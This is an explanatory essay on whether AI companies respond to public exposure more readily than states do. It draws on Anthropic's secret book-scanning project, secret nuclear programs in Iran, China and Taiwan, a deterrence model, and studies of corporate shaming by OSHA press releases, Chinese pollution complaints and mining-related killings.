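# Whether AI companies are more sensitive to public exposure than states

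## What does it mean to be sensitive to exposure?

Exposure occurs when someone outside an organisation's control publicly reveals conduct that the organisation had hidden or not disclosed. That someone may be a journalist, a former employee, a court or an open-source analyst (a person or group that draws conclusions from public material such as commercial satellite images, permits and company filings). An organisation is sensitive to exposure to the extent that it changes its conduct because it has been exposed or expects to be. Much of the thinking on the subject comes from arms control, where governments hide weapons programs from each other. The question of sensitivity now also arises for the private companies that train AI models. They depend on staff, customers, investors and regulators, any of whom might respond to a revelation in ways that harm the company.

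In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran went on to enrich uranium there for years. In early 2024, the AI company Anthropic stepped up its own secret project, buying books in bulk, slicing off their spines and scanning the pages to train its Claude models. An internal planning document included the line "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this," according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Price (2026), *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan*. A judge unsealed the document in January 2026, in a copyright suit that Anthropic had agreed to settle for $1.5 billion the previous August. By then the company had scanned millions of books, and the court had ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. The settlement concerned how Anthropic had acquired other material, including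 millions of pirated copies, as Saueurs (2026) reported in *Project Panama*.

### From detection to cost

Publishing a secret has little effect on an organisation unless several conditions are all met. Someone has to detect the conduct, tie it to that organisation, and show that it breaks a rule or an expectation. The news then has to reach people who care about it and can penalise the organisation, such as employees, customers, investors, voters, courts or allies.

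For AI, detection usually starts with hardware. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Gan (2026) explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* that in practice it means the chips, data centers and electricity that a lab uses. A training run is one continuous effort to produce or improve a model by using many chips to adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Analysts measure the size of a run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations performed during the run. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement limiting AI could set its threshold in either unit.

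Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) but may miss smaller ones. A satellite image shows at most a building's capacity. Gan points out that serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research all use the same chips. An analyst who has found the building therefore still does not know whether a training run is happening inside it.

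Identifying who owns AI chips is a separate task from locating them, and it is sometimes easier. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its search for the buildings that house them covered only large sites, and those it identified held 15 percent of the chips.

The exposed conduct must also violate some standard. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2004) defines accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability in this sense presupposes that people generally accept the standards as legitimate. Readers who disliked Anthropic's shredding of books could appeal to an expectation about how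 people should treat books, but they had no rule to point to because the court had already found the practice lawful.

Showing a breach also takes evidence that people believe. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote in 1961 that it must "impress the public as authoritative and impartial". In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) describes how the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to win support for the charge and left many allies convinced that the United States could not keep its evidence straight. Roberts adds that allies may also find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to commit to punishing anyone.

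An audience can accept the evidence and still not care. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Roberts observes, showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq, because the cheating did not endanger either group.

Iklé worried mainly about what happens after detection. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) considers a violator who risks detection because the likely consequences do not outweigh the gains. In the 1961 article, he warned that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He had little faith in world opinion because he thought people soon forget. Punishment also has downsides for whoever imposes it. In Gan's model of two countries that agree to pause AI development, a country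 that catches the other cheating restarts its own program only if the strategic value it recovers (1.2 in the illustrative numbers) exceeds the added cost and risk (0.8). An employee considering resigning in protest, or a customer considering switching suppliers, faces a similar choice on a smaller scale.

### When fear of exposure deters

Deterrence, as the word is used here for exposure, means not starting something for fear that it will come out. The simple condition for it is

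p × C > V

where p is the probability of exposure, C is what exposure would cost the organisation, and V is the value of the hidden conduct. Detection and attribution go into p. The broken rule, the audience and its power to punish go into C.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, calculates that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to firms. A company complies if the cost of complying is below the probability of detection times the sum of the fine and its other losses. The cost of complying is equivalent to V, since it is what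 the company saves by breaking the rule.

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, to compare a state with a firm.

| | Value of hidden conduct (V) | Cost of exposure (C) | Probability (p) | Expected cost (p × C) | Deterred? | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a secret weapons program | 100 | 150 | 50% | 75 | No | above 67% |
| Firm with a secret training practice | 10 | 30 | 50% | 15 | Yes | above 33% |
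| Same firm, more valuable practice | 40 | 30 | 50% | 15 | No | none is enough |

The firm would lose a fifth as much from exposure as the state would, but its project is worth only a tenth as much, so the firm holds back and the state does not. The size of the loss matters less than its ratio to the value of the project. The last row shows that this result does not hold for every firm. Managers who believe that a hidden technique will decide which company leads the industry may value it so highly that no chance of being caught would stop them.

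Gan's pause agreement provides a worked example for countries. Complying is worth 2.5 to each side, a secret advance is worth 3.2 if nobody catches it in time, and one that the other side does catch is worth 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it stays hidden, and discovery takes away 2.2. The break-even detection probability is 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 percent. Detection at that rate removes the motive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it 68 percent of the time. These payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the national values behind them.

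The condition also explains why Iklé thought little of penalties that merely restore the earlier situation. If cheaters who are caught lose only what they gained, then C equals V, and p × C cannot exceed V however good the detection is. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A company is in this position if it dodges a licence fee and, when caught, only has to pay that fee.

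The longer a secret practice lasts, the more likely it is to be exposed. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and has an 80 percent chance of spotting a deficiency in a control it inspects. The chance of catching a given deficiency is therefore 32 percent in one audit and 68.6 percent over three. With these odds in the firm's row of the table and one audit a year, the firm would narrowly accept the risk of a practice that lasts one year (expected cost 9.6 against a value of 10) but would drop one that needs three years to yield the same value (20.6 against 10).

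In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling C. Becker reports that people with judicial experience generally think the probability matters more, though he found no prominent theory that explained why. Sometimes p and C rise together. Civil nuclear power gives a state more technical capacity to build a bomb, but Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that it also makes a parallel weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more expensive for the state.

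### Stopping after exposure

Reaction means changing conduct after it has been exposed. The probability of exposure no longer matters at that point, and some of the damage will stay whatever the organisation does next. The organisation has reason to stop if the damage it would avoid by stopping outweighs the value it still expects from the conduct.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 units of value in the invented state's program still lie ahead, and that stopping would spare the state 60 of the 150 units of cost. The state carries on, because stopping would lose it more than it saved. Now suppose the firm has already trained its model, so that only 3 units of value remain, and stopping would spare it 8. The firm stops. An observer might well count that as a success for exposure, but it would be a limited one, since the firm keeps the model. If the whole penalty were for past conduct, the firm would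 have no reason to stop, even though a higher chance of exposure might have kept it from starting.

Stigler makes the related point that a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. In *When Do Threats Work?*, Pauly (2025) bases a theory of international coercion on the similar idea that targets do not give in if they expect to be punished anyway. South Africa's leaders thought that conceding on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because the pressure over apartheid would continue. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Pauly notes that American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts.

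### Six responses

Organisations answer exposure in different ways, and it helps to have a fixed scale for them.

- Silence: the organisation gives no answer of substance.
- Denial: it disputes the facts or its own part in them.
- Disclosure: it confirms or publishes the facts and carries on.
- Legal regularisation: it gets a permit, licence, ruling or settlement that puts the conduct on a lawful footing, and carries on.
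- Partial change: it stops or alters some of the conduct.
- Abandonment: it ends the conduct.

Only partial change and abandonment count as changed conduct. Disclosure does not, though it is easy to mistake for changed conduct because an organisation that was hiding something has started to talk. Pauly finds that Iraq's admissions about its past weapons programs consistently matched what it thought its opponents already knew. An organisation gives up little by making such admissions, and they may tell outsiders little.

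Legal regularisation is harder to classify because it can be very expensive. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was the largest known copyright recovery in history, according to the plaintiffs' lead lawyer. Yet the company's deputy general counsel said that the 2025 ruling remained intact and that the settlement did not concern whether Anthropic could use the material to develop AI. The scale measures what an organisation did, though a large payment may still deter other companies. Counting the payment itself as changed conduct would bias any comparison with states, because companies can buy or win legality through permit offices and courts. Governments have fewer such routes, although they can do something similar by declaring a secret plant to inspectors and continuing to run it.

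### What the record leaves out

When managers drop a plan because someone asks how it would look in a newspaper, nobody outside learns of it. The known cases of exposure are therefore a skewed sample. They come from organisations that went ahead, presumably because they thought the project would stay secret or was worth the risk.

Nuclear sanctions show how misleading a visible success rate can be. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the American threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to halt weapons programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The visible success rate was low because the states with the most to lose from sanctions never started programs, and those that did were insulated, inward-looking regimes on which sanctions had little effect.

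Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, traces a long dispute among political scientists to the same cause. One pair of researchers counted 34 successes among 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend a third party, but another pair accepted only ten of the cases as real tests and at most two as successes. Fearon argues that challengers who start a crisis against a credible defender are usually determined, so the most credible threats can fail most often once a crisis has begun. The same may hold for companies. If fear of exposure stops most of them early, the ones outsiders catch will look stubborn. But anyone can claim successes that no one can see, so the argument needs evidence of the kind Miller looked for, such as a fall in the number of new programs after the threat became credible.

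The other difficulty is that organisations often change for several reasons at once. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, the year after Natanz became public, but Pauly attributes this to military threats that the American invasion of Iraq had made credible, and the retreat was only partial. Libya gave up its program the same year, after the invasion and long negotiations, and after Britain and the United States had privately shown it how much they already knew. It is just as hard to tell why Anthropic began buying books. A co-founder had downloaded pirated copies in 2021, and by early 2024 the company was paying for books. Fear of a lawsuit could explain the change, and so could the company's wish, recorded in the unsealed documents, for text that would teach Claude to write well. Pauly could use tapes of Saddam's meetings to see which pressures Iraqi leaders thought they faced,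 but the closest equivalent for a company is usually a document that a court has forced into public view.

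## What has exposure done to governments with hidden weapons programs?

Most governments that build weapons in secret are afraid of a particular enemy. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Taiwan's leaders wondered whether the United States would still come to their aid in a war (Farley 2019, *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*). Asia Times cites a 2025 article by Emily Gill, who argues that China's leaders increasingly fear American surveillance and precision weapons could find and destroy their fairly small nuclear force before they could fire back.

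Secrecy protects a program until the weapon exists. Before then, rivals can bomb the site, cut off supplies or threaten sanctions, and afterwards they have to be more careful. Farley writes that Taiwan wanted to get within a few months of a bomb without building one, presumably because neither China nor the United States could react that quickly.

A government that stops its program gives up that protection, and usually other benefits too. Iran made its enrichment program a matter of national pride, with an annual holiday on 9 April. A program is also something to bargain with, and South Korea got American promises of security and economic support in return for restraint. Leaders also have to consider their own survival. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, eight years after he gave up Libya's program. All of these benefits are part of V in the condition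 p × C > V, so a government may accept a great deal of embarrassment and continue its program.

### Iran: Natanz, then Fordow

At a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, Iranian exiles revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak (National Defense University, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, 2012). They mistakenly thought Natanz was for making reactor fuel. Four months later, Albright and Hinderstein published commercial satellite images of the site in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2002). Judging by the buildings, they thought it was unlikely to be a fuel plant and more likely to be a gas centrifuge plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and the product can be used in reactors or, at higher enrichment, in bombs.

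American intelligence agencies already knew about Natanz. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), published on Arms Control Wonk, the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis concludes that the United States had given the site's coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, before the exiles held their press conference. The IAEA was therefore already looking into Natanz when the public heard of it, and nobody can say how much of what followed was due to the publicity.

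Iran stalled at first and cancelled a visit by the IAEA's head in December 2002. By February 2003, it had installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings at a pilot plant, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003), and it planned to put more than 50,000 centrifuges in the main facility. Building these plants in secret may not have broken any rule. Albright and Hinderstein note that Iran's inspection agreement did not require it to open a new plant to inspectors until six months before nuclear material arrived. The breaches the IAEA later found concerned nuclear material and experiments that Iran had failed to report.

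In October 2003, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and in November 2004 it accepted a broader suspension. As with Iran's weapons work in 2003, the invasion of Iraq may explain the concession as well as the exposure does. But Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step that prepares uranium for enrichment, in August 2005, removed the IAEA's seals at Natanz in January 2006 and announced in April that it had enriched uranium. *Satellite Photo Shows Activity at Iran Nuclear Plant* (Associated Press, 2006) describes a photo from January 2006 that showed seven buildings under construction, all of which had appeared within the past year. Iran had evidently kept building at the site during the suspension.

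In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been secretly building another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Construction had begun around 2006, after Natanz became public. Iran had told the IAEA about Fordow a few days before the announcement, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. It then finished the plant and enriched uranium there. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped enriching at Fordow in return for sanctions relief, but it resumed in 2019, after the United States had left the deal. American aircraft bombed the site in June 2025.

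On the response scale, Iran answered the exposure of Natanz with disclosure and then with a partial change that lasted about two years. It then ran the plant openly under inspection, which comes closest to legal regularisation, although the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to stop. Iran answered the exposure of Fordow with disclosure. Exposure got inspectors into both plants and probably contributed to the delay at Natanz. But it did not end Iran's secrecy, and Iran built its next plant, Fordow, under a mountain, where it would be harder to bomb.

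### China's missile silos

Unlike Iran, which argued its case, China has hardly responded to the discovery of its missile silos. In the summer of 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite images found what looked like three enormous silo fields under construction in the country's northern deserts. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists spotted the one near Hami in pictures from the company Planet, as Shephard Media reported in *China splurges on yet more missile silos*. Work on the fields had started in March 2020, and the government could still have cancelled most of it when the researchers found them.

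China kept building its missile silos after they were exposed. Later in 2021, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* described significant progress at all three sites and noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied that the holes were for missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 120 silos near Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 near Yulin, and estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s. Chinese officials complain that the Pentagon exaggerates, but they have never denied the silo fields and have barely acknowledged them. Reuters' *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (May 2026) reported that China had built more than 80 launch pads and three octagonal installations near Hami.

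Outsiders can count silos as long as governments let companies sell satellite images, but it is harder to see what is inside them. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several companies and found no sign of widespread loading, though that does not rule it out. They also saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen in the spring of 2024, which they connect with American intelligence reports that corruption had left China with silo lids that did not open properly. If they are right, the covers, which are the clearest change of plan outsiders have seen at the fields, were there for repairs.

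China's response to the discovery of its missile silos counts as silence. It has made a few small moves towards openness since 2021, such as holding arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 and giving advance notice of a missile test in 2024, but no evidence connects them with the discovery. China has also stopped reporting its separated plutonium to the IAEA, but its last report was in 2017, before anyone found the silos.

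However, this is weaker evidence about exposure than it looks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-armed state and sets no limit on its missiles, so the analysts had not caught it breaking a clear rule. China may also not have minded much. A missile force deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and China does not seem to have tried hard to hide 320 silos spaced about three kilometres apart in open desert.

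### Taiwan and its patron

Taiwan gave up its program, and the public was among the last to find out. The United States had been trying to stop it since the 1970s. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) traces this history through declassified documents. Taiwan had bought a research reactor of the same type that India used for its 1974 test, and it kept asking European companies for reprocessing equipment, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. After an American visit in the early 1970s, Taiwanese officials promised to suspend these attempts. When the United States learned in 1976 that talks about the equipment had resumed, Taiwan made the same promise again.

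In January 1977, inspectors in Taiwan found what looked like an attempt to hide an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond, through which someone could have removed fuel rods. The United States demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor and redirect its research, and supplied a draft of the reply it wanted from Premier Chiang Ching-kuo. Chiang accepted the basic demands. The next year, another American team found signs of a secret enrichment program. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and then declared that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

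That was not true for long, if it was ever true. By the 1980s Taiwan was again working towards a bomb, but the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, was a CIA informant. Chang defected in January 1988. He told the BBC in *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* that he took no documents with him, and that the Americans already had their proof and only wanted someone to confirm it. Chiang, by then president, died within days of the defection. Cheung reports in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that American officials took the opportunity to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui. According to the BBC, Taiwan was then one or two years away from a bomb, and the United States got it to end the program within a month.

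Newspapers broke the story in March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), Taiwan had by then stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium and had closed its largest civilian reactor. It also handed over its heavy water, which certain reactors need, and Farley writes that by late 1988 the United States had no significant concerns left. Taiwan abandoned the program, but not because of exposure, which here means publication, since nobody had published anything when it gave in. Its leaders gave in because the United States, which they relied on for arms and protection, had proof and was prepared to use it.

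Burr thinks the secrecy may have helped, since Chiang had less reason to worry about public opinion at home. American officials kept the matter out of international forums, and Farley says they wanted to spare Taiwan embarrassment. Taiwan's dependence on the United States was not enough to hold it to its promises without checking. It had broken or evaded several over fifteen years, and the United States found out because it had inspectors on the ground and a spy near the top of the program.

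### Can publicity make violations more common?

American officials had another reason to keep quiet in cases like this. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that revealing a violation can encourage other governments to commit the same one. A government that learns that many others are cheating may conclude that the rule matters little and that breaking it would do little harm to its reputation. They call this the pessimism mechanism. If the cheat is a neighbour or an enemy, the government may also want its own bomb for protection, which they call the threat mechanism.

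They formalise this as a game between a violator, another state that is deciding whether to copy it, and an enforcer that knows more than the others do. A simplified version shows how it works. Say a government values keeping to the rule at w. Having a bomb is worth b to it in any case, and a further d if its neighbour has one. If s is the chance, as far as the government can tell, that the neighbour is secretly building a bomb, it will keep to the rule as long as

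w > b + s × d

Suppose w is 4, b is 2 and d is 3. Before anything is made public, the government puts s at 0.25, so the right-hand side is 2.75, which is less than w, and the government holds back. If an enforcer publishes proof, s becomes 1, the right-hand side rises to 5 and the government starts its own program. If the publicity makes the neighbour stop, s falls to zero, the right-hand side falls to 2 and the government holds back. Carnegie and Carson conclude that an enforcer should reveal a violation unless the violator will not back down and others would follow its example.

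The same formula shows why hiding violations is risky. If governments come to suspect that the enforcer keeps the worst cases to itself, silence no longer reassures them. With these numbers, a government that puts the chance above 67 percent will build a bomb without any news. The pessimism mechanism would work by lowering w, but in the published model a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply. That half of the argument therefore rests on the historical cases, not the mathematics.

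Carnegie and Carson study thirteen nuclear programs that the United States knew about after 1967. They find that it hid what it knew about five of them, in Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, until 1990, Iraq. In all five cases, American officials thought that the government would not stop and that others might react. The United States shared what it knew about the other eight. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, wrote of Israel's program in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and the Nixon administration accepted an unannounced Israeli arsenal. Israel has kept its weapons ever since, even after the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave details of them to a British newspaper in 1986.

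Brazil's case suggests that publicity can spoil a concession. In 1975 it secretly agreed to cancel an order for German reprocessing plants in exchange for American arms and security guarantees. Someone leaked the deal to the American press, and Brazil pulled out. American pressure later annoyed Brazil and Argentina so much that the two rivals began to cooperate on nuclear technology.

Carnegie and Carson consider several other explanations for the pattern. One is that the United States was covering for its friends, but India and Iraq were not allies. Another is that it wanted to avoid looking weak, but it publicised programs in Argentina and Brazil that it did not expect to stop. They concede that more than one cause could have explained Pakistan's case on its own.

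A more serious problem for anyone interested in public exposure is that the study's definition of publicity includes telling other governments in private. This is why Taiwan is among the publicised cases. In South Korea's case, also classed as publicised, American officials quietly consulted nuclear suppliers and fed stories to newspapers. The study therefore compares sharing intelligence with withholding it, and offers much less evidence on how private pressure compares with press coverage. It also mainly shows what American officials believed. They may have been right that other states would copy Israel, but because they kept Israel's secret as best they could, the cases do not show what full publicity would have done.

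Hiding violations has also rarely stopped them. Four of the five governments whose programs the United States hid ended up with nuclear weapons, though it chose to hide these programs because it expected to fail to stop them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how far Iraq's program had advanced, and the IAEA gained stronger powers. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) finds that when the agency became better at protecting secret intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. This is probably the paper's best evidence for private disclosure, because it concerns results as well as motives. Open-source analysts cannot easily copy this approach, because they have no means of punishing a government and anyone who looks can find the same evidence in commercial images.

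### What the research on shaming adds

Human rights researchers have many more cases to work with. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) followed 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, recorded whether Amnesty International, two Western news magazines and the UN's human rights commission had criticised each one, and compared abuses the following year. The analysis allowed for earlier abuses, income, population, democracy and war. Governments rarely cut back on killings, torture and other political terror after criticism. Disappearances rose slightly, as did torture, which went up by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 2 for each additional source of criticism. Political rights, such as fair elections, often improved, although this effect was statistically uncertain in the basic analysis and clearer after three years. Hafner-Burton suggests that some leaders can pass an election law more easily than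 they can control their police, and that others use violence to cancel out the reforms they have made. The study cannot fully rule out that critics speak up when abuses are already getting worse.

The source of the criticism also matters. In Public Seminar, the political scientist Rochelle Terman concludes that governments take criticism from friends and allies more seriously, but that allies are reluctant to offer it. Rivals criticise each other all the time and often provoke defiance. When Western donors suspended aid over Uganda's 2009 anti-homosexuality bill, Ugandan politicians rallied to the bill as a stand against foreign bullying. The weapons cases fit this pattern fairly well. Taiwan was criticised by its protector, while Iran and China were criticised mostly by governments they already regarded as hostile.

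Still, human rights data are an imperfect guide to how exposure affects weapons programs. A government can close an enrichment plant with a single order but cannot end torture in hundreds of police stations that way, so a weapons program should be easier to stop. However, the government may think its survival depends on the plant. Other states also have more reason to respond when a neighbour builds a bomb than when it mistreats its own citizens, and they may respond by building a bomb themselves.

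### When governments gave way

The table compares the main cases. South Korea began a formal weapons program in the mid-1970s and suspended it in December 1976, after the United States threatened to withhold loans for South Korea's nuclear industry and $225 million a year in military aid.

| Government | How the secret came out | Reliance on the United States | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1988 | To the United States in private, then to the press | High | Abandonment |
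| South Korea, 1975–76 | To other governments in private, with leaks to the press | High | Suspended the program, close to abandonment |
| Brazil, 1970s–80s | To other governments, with open American pressure | Low | Carried on until 1990 |
| Iran (Natanz), 2002 | To the IAEA in private, then to the public | None | Partial change, later reversed |
| China, 2021 | To the public | None | Silence |

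Reliance on the United States fits the outcomes better than publicity does, though five cases are too few to settle the matter. South Korea relied on the United States and gave way despite some press coverage. Israel also needed American support, but the United States did not believe it could force Israel to disarm and stopped trying. Reliance is therefore not enough unless the protector cares more about stopping the weapon than about avoiding a quarrel with its ally.

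Timing also mattered. South Korea stopped its program after about two years, and Carnegie and Carson note that the United States generally had more leverage over less advanced programs. Taiwan was much closer to a bomb, but by then the United States had a witness whose account Taiwan's leaders could not plausibly deny. Both governments could also back down without public humiliation and keep American protection.

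Burr pointed out in 2007 that almost none of this applied to Iran. The United States had no embassy there and no security guarantee to withdraw, and the Iranian public largely supported the program. Iran nevertheless stopped enriching at Fordow for about four years under the 2015 deal. By then the plant had been public knowledge for six years, but Iran could now get rid of sanctions by stopping. It resumed once the United States had brought them back.

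## How have companies in other industries responded to exposure?

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure on companies better than on governments, because thousands of companies break the same rules, and sometimes chance decides which of them the public hears about. Economists can compare the firms that got publicity with similar firms that did not. They can even detect deterrence, which is usually hard to observe. The best studies deal with workplace safety in the United States, pollution in China and killings around mines. Satellite detection of methane leaks more closely resembles outside monitoring of AI companies' compute, but the evidence is rougher because there is no control group.

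### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines employers who break safety rules. In 2009 it began issuing a press release whenever a fine reached $40,000, and it sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. An employer fined $41,000 would get a press release, while one fined $39,000 would not, even though both had probably behaved about equally badly. Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to study how other workplaces behaved after OSHA publicised a violator.

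After an OSHA press release, other companies within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. By comparison, a typical inspection leads to 48 percent fewer violations when OSHA returns to the same facility. Injuries also fell after press releases. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one release. This is presumably because a release reaches many workplaces, while an inspection mainly changes one. As a rough check, if the two percentages applied equally everywhere, a release would have to reach about 140 workplaces to equal 210 inspections.

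OSHA had not exposed any of these neighbouring employers, so this is deterrence. In terms of the condition p × C > V, they probably learned from the releases that C had gone up, since a serious violation now brought publicity as well as a fine. Companies made changes only where they faced a threat of union action, and Johnson's evidence suggests that they wanted to avoid a costly response from their own workers.

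Johnson's *Online Appendix* addresses the study's main weakness, which is that nobody can observe compliance at a workplace unless OSHA inspects it, and a press release may affect which workplaces OSHA inspects. If a release prompted workers at fairly safe sites to call in inspectors, the average inspected site would look safer even if no employer had changed anything. The drop in injuries makes it less likely that this explains the whole result. Few readers would have doubted the releases, because they came from a regulator that had already visited the site and imposed a fine, whereas an analyst with a satellite image has no such authority.

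### Public and private complaints in China

The history of nuclear programs offers little evidence on whether publicity works better than a private complaint, because Carnegie and Carson counted both as publicity. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) compared them directly in an experiment in China. Firms across the country that had violated pollution standards were assigned to different kinds of citizen complaint. Some complaints went to the regulator publicly, over social media, and others privately. A control group got neither.

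*Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI research center, reports that public complaints about polluting factories substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private complaints caused only marginal declines. When complaints had more likes and shares, regulators were 40 percent more likely to reply in writing and 65 percent more likely to investigate on site. Firms in the control group did not pollute more, so regulators had apparently not just shifted their attention from some factories to others.

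The 2024 journal version of *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* suggests that public complaints made regulators care less about economic growth and more about avoiding trouble with the public over pollution. This may explain why private pressure failed here when it had worked on Taiwan. The United States could threaten to stop protecting Taiwan, but a citizen who writes privately to a Chinese regulator cannot threaten anybody. Making the complaint public gives the regulator some reason to act on it.

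The experiment's main weakness is that every complaint went to a regulator, so it cannot show what publicity does when no official is able or willing to act. The 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement* notes that the complaints also went through channels the Chinese state had approved. Regulators might pay less attention if such complaints became routine.

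### Mining companies and the stock market

Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky, in *The Value of Names*, studied how investors responded to the murders of activists involved in mining disputes. The victims included indigenous leaders, clergy and trade unionists. The data, which the economists described in ProMarket (2021), cover 354 killings in 31 countries between 1998 and 2019, but listed companies were involved in only some of them. No company in the study faced a legal penalty, so expected fines are unlikely to explain any loss.

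The method is called an event study. For each day after a killing, the economists predicted how a company's shares would have moved anyway, and subtracted the prediction from what actually happened:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

If a company's shares should have risen by 1 percent and instead fell by 1 percent, the abnormal return is −2 percent. For a company worth $5 billion, that means a market value $100 million lower than expected. The economists then checked the results against mining companies in the same country that had no connection with the killing.

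The median company named in news coverage of a killing lost more than $100 million over ten days, and the losses lasted. Hedge funds and similar investors sold shares in the named companies. These companies also signed 32 percent fewer new contracts and gained 39 percent fewer new corporate customers from North America and Europe. Publicity was clearly part of the cause, because there was no such loss when other big stories filled the news, and companies that operated near a killing but weren't named had no significant loss.

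Even so, the killings continued. They are more common where governments depend more on mining royalties, though this is only a correlation. Kreitmeir and colleagues suggest that people near the mine may profit from violence while shareholders elsewhere lose money from it. Some of the killers, such as paramilitaries, may not work for the company, in which case its managers could not simply order them to stop.

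The study's main weakness as evidence about sensitivity is that share prices show how investors reacted, not how the companies responded. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so the fall is a good estimate of C, the cost of exposure. But a company whose shares have crashed can still be at "silence" on the response scale.

A company might take the loss and carry on for several reasons. Its managers may not feel the loss much, especially if founders or a trust control the votes, as at some AI companies. A hundred million dollars may be little compared with decades of income from a mine. Investors might not bid the shares back up even if the company reformed. Quartz reports that institutional investors do sell after such events, but that lasting changes in corporate behaviour are hard to track. One of its examples of a less meaningful change is BHP Billiton's decision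 to drop "Billiton" from its name two years after a dam at one of the company's joint ventures in Brazil burst and killed 19 people.

### How the UN reports methane leaks

Methane is the main component of natural gas and causes about a third of current global warming. Satellites can see a large leak, as they can a data center, whether or not the operator discloses it. In 2023 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which sends free warnings about large leaks to the governments and companies that could stop them.

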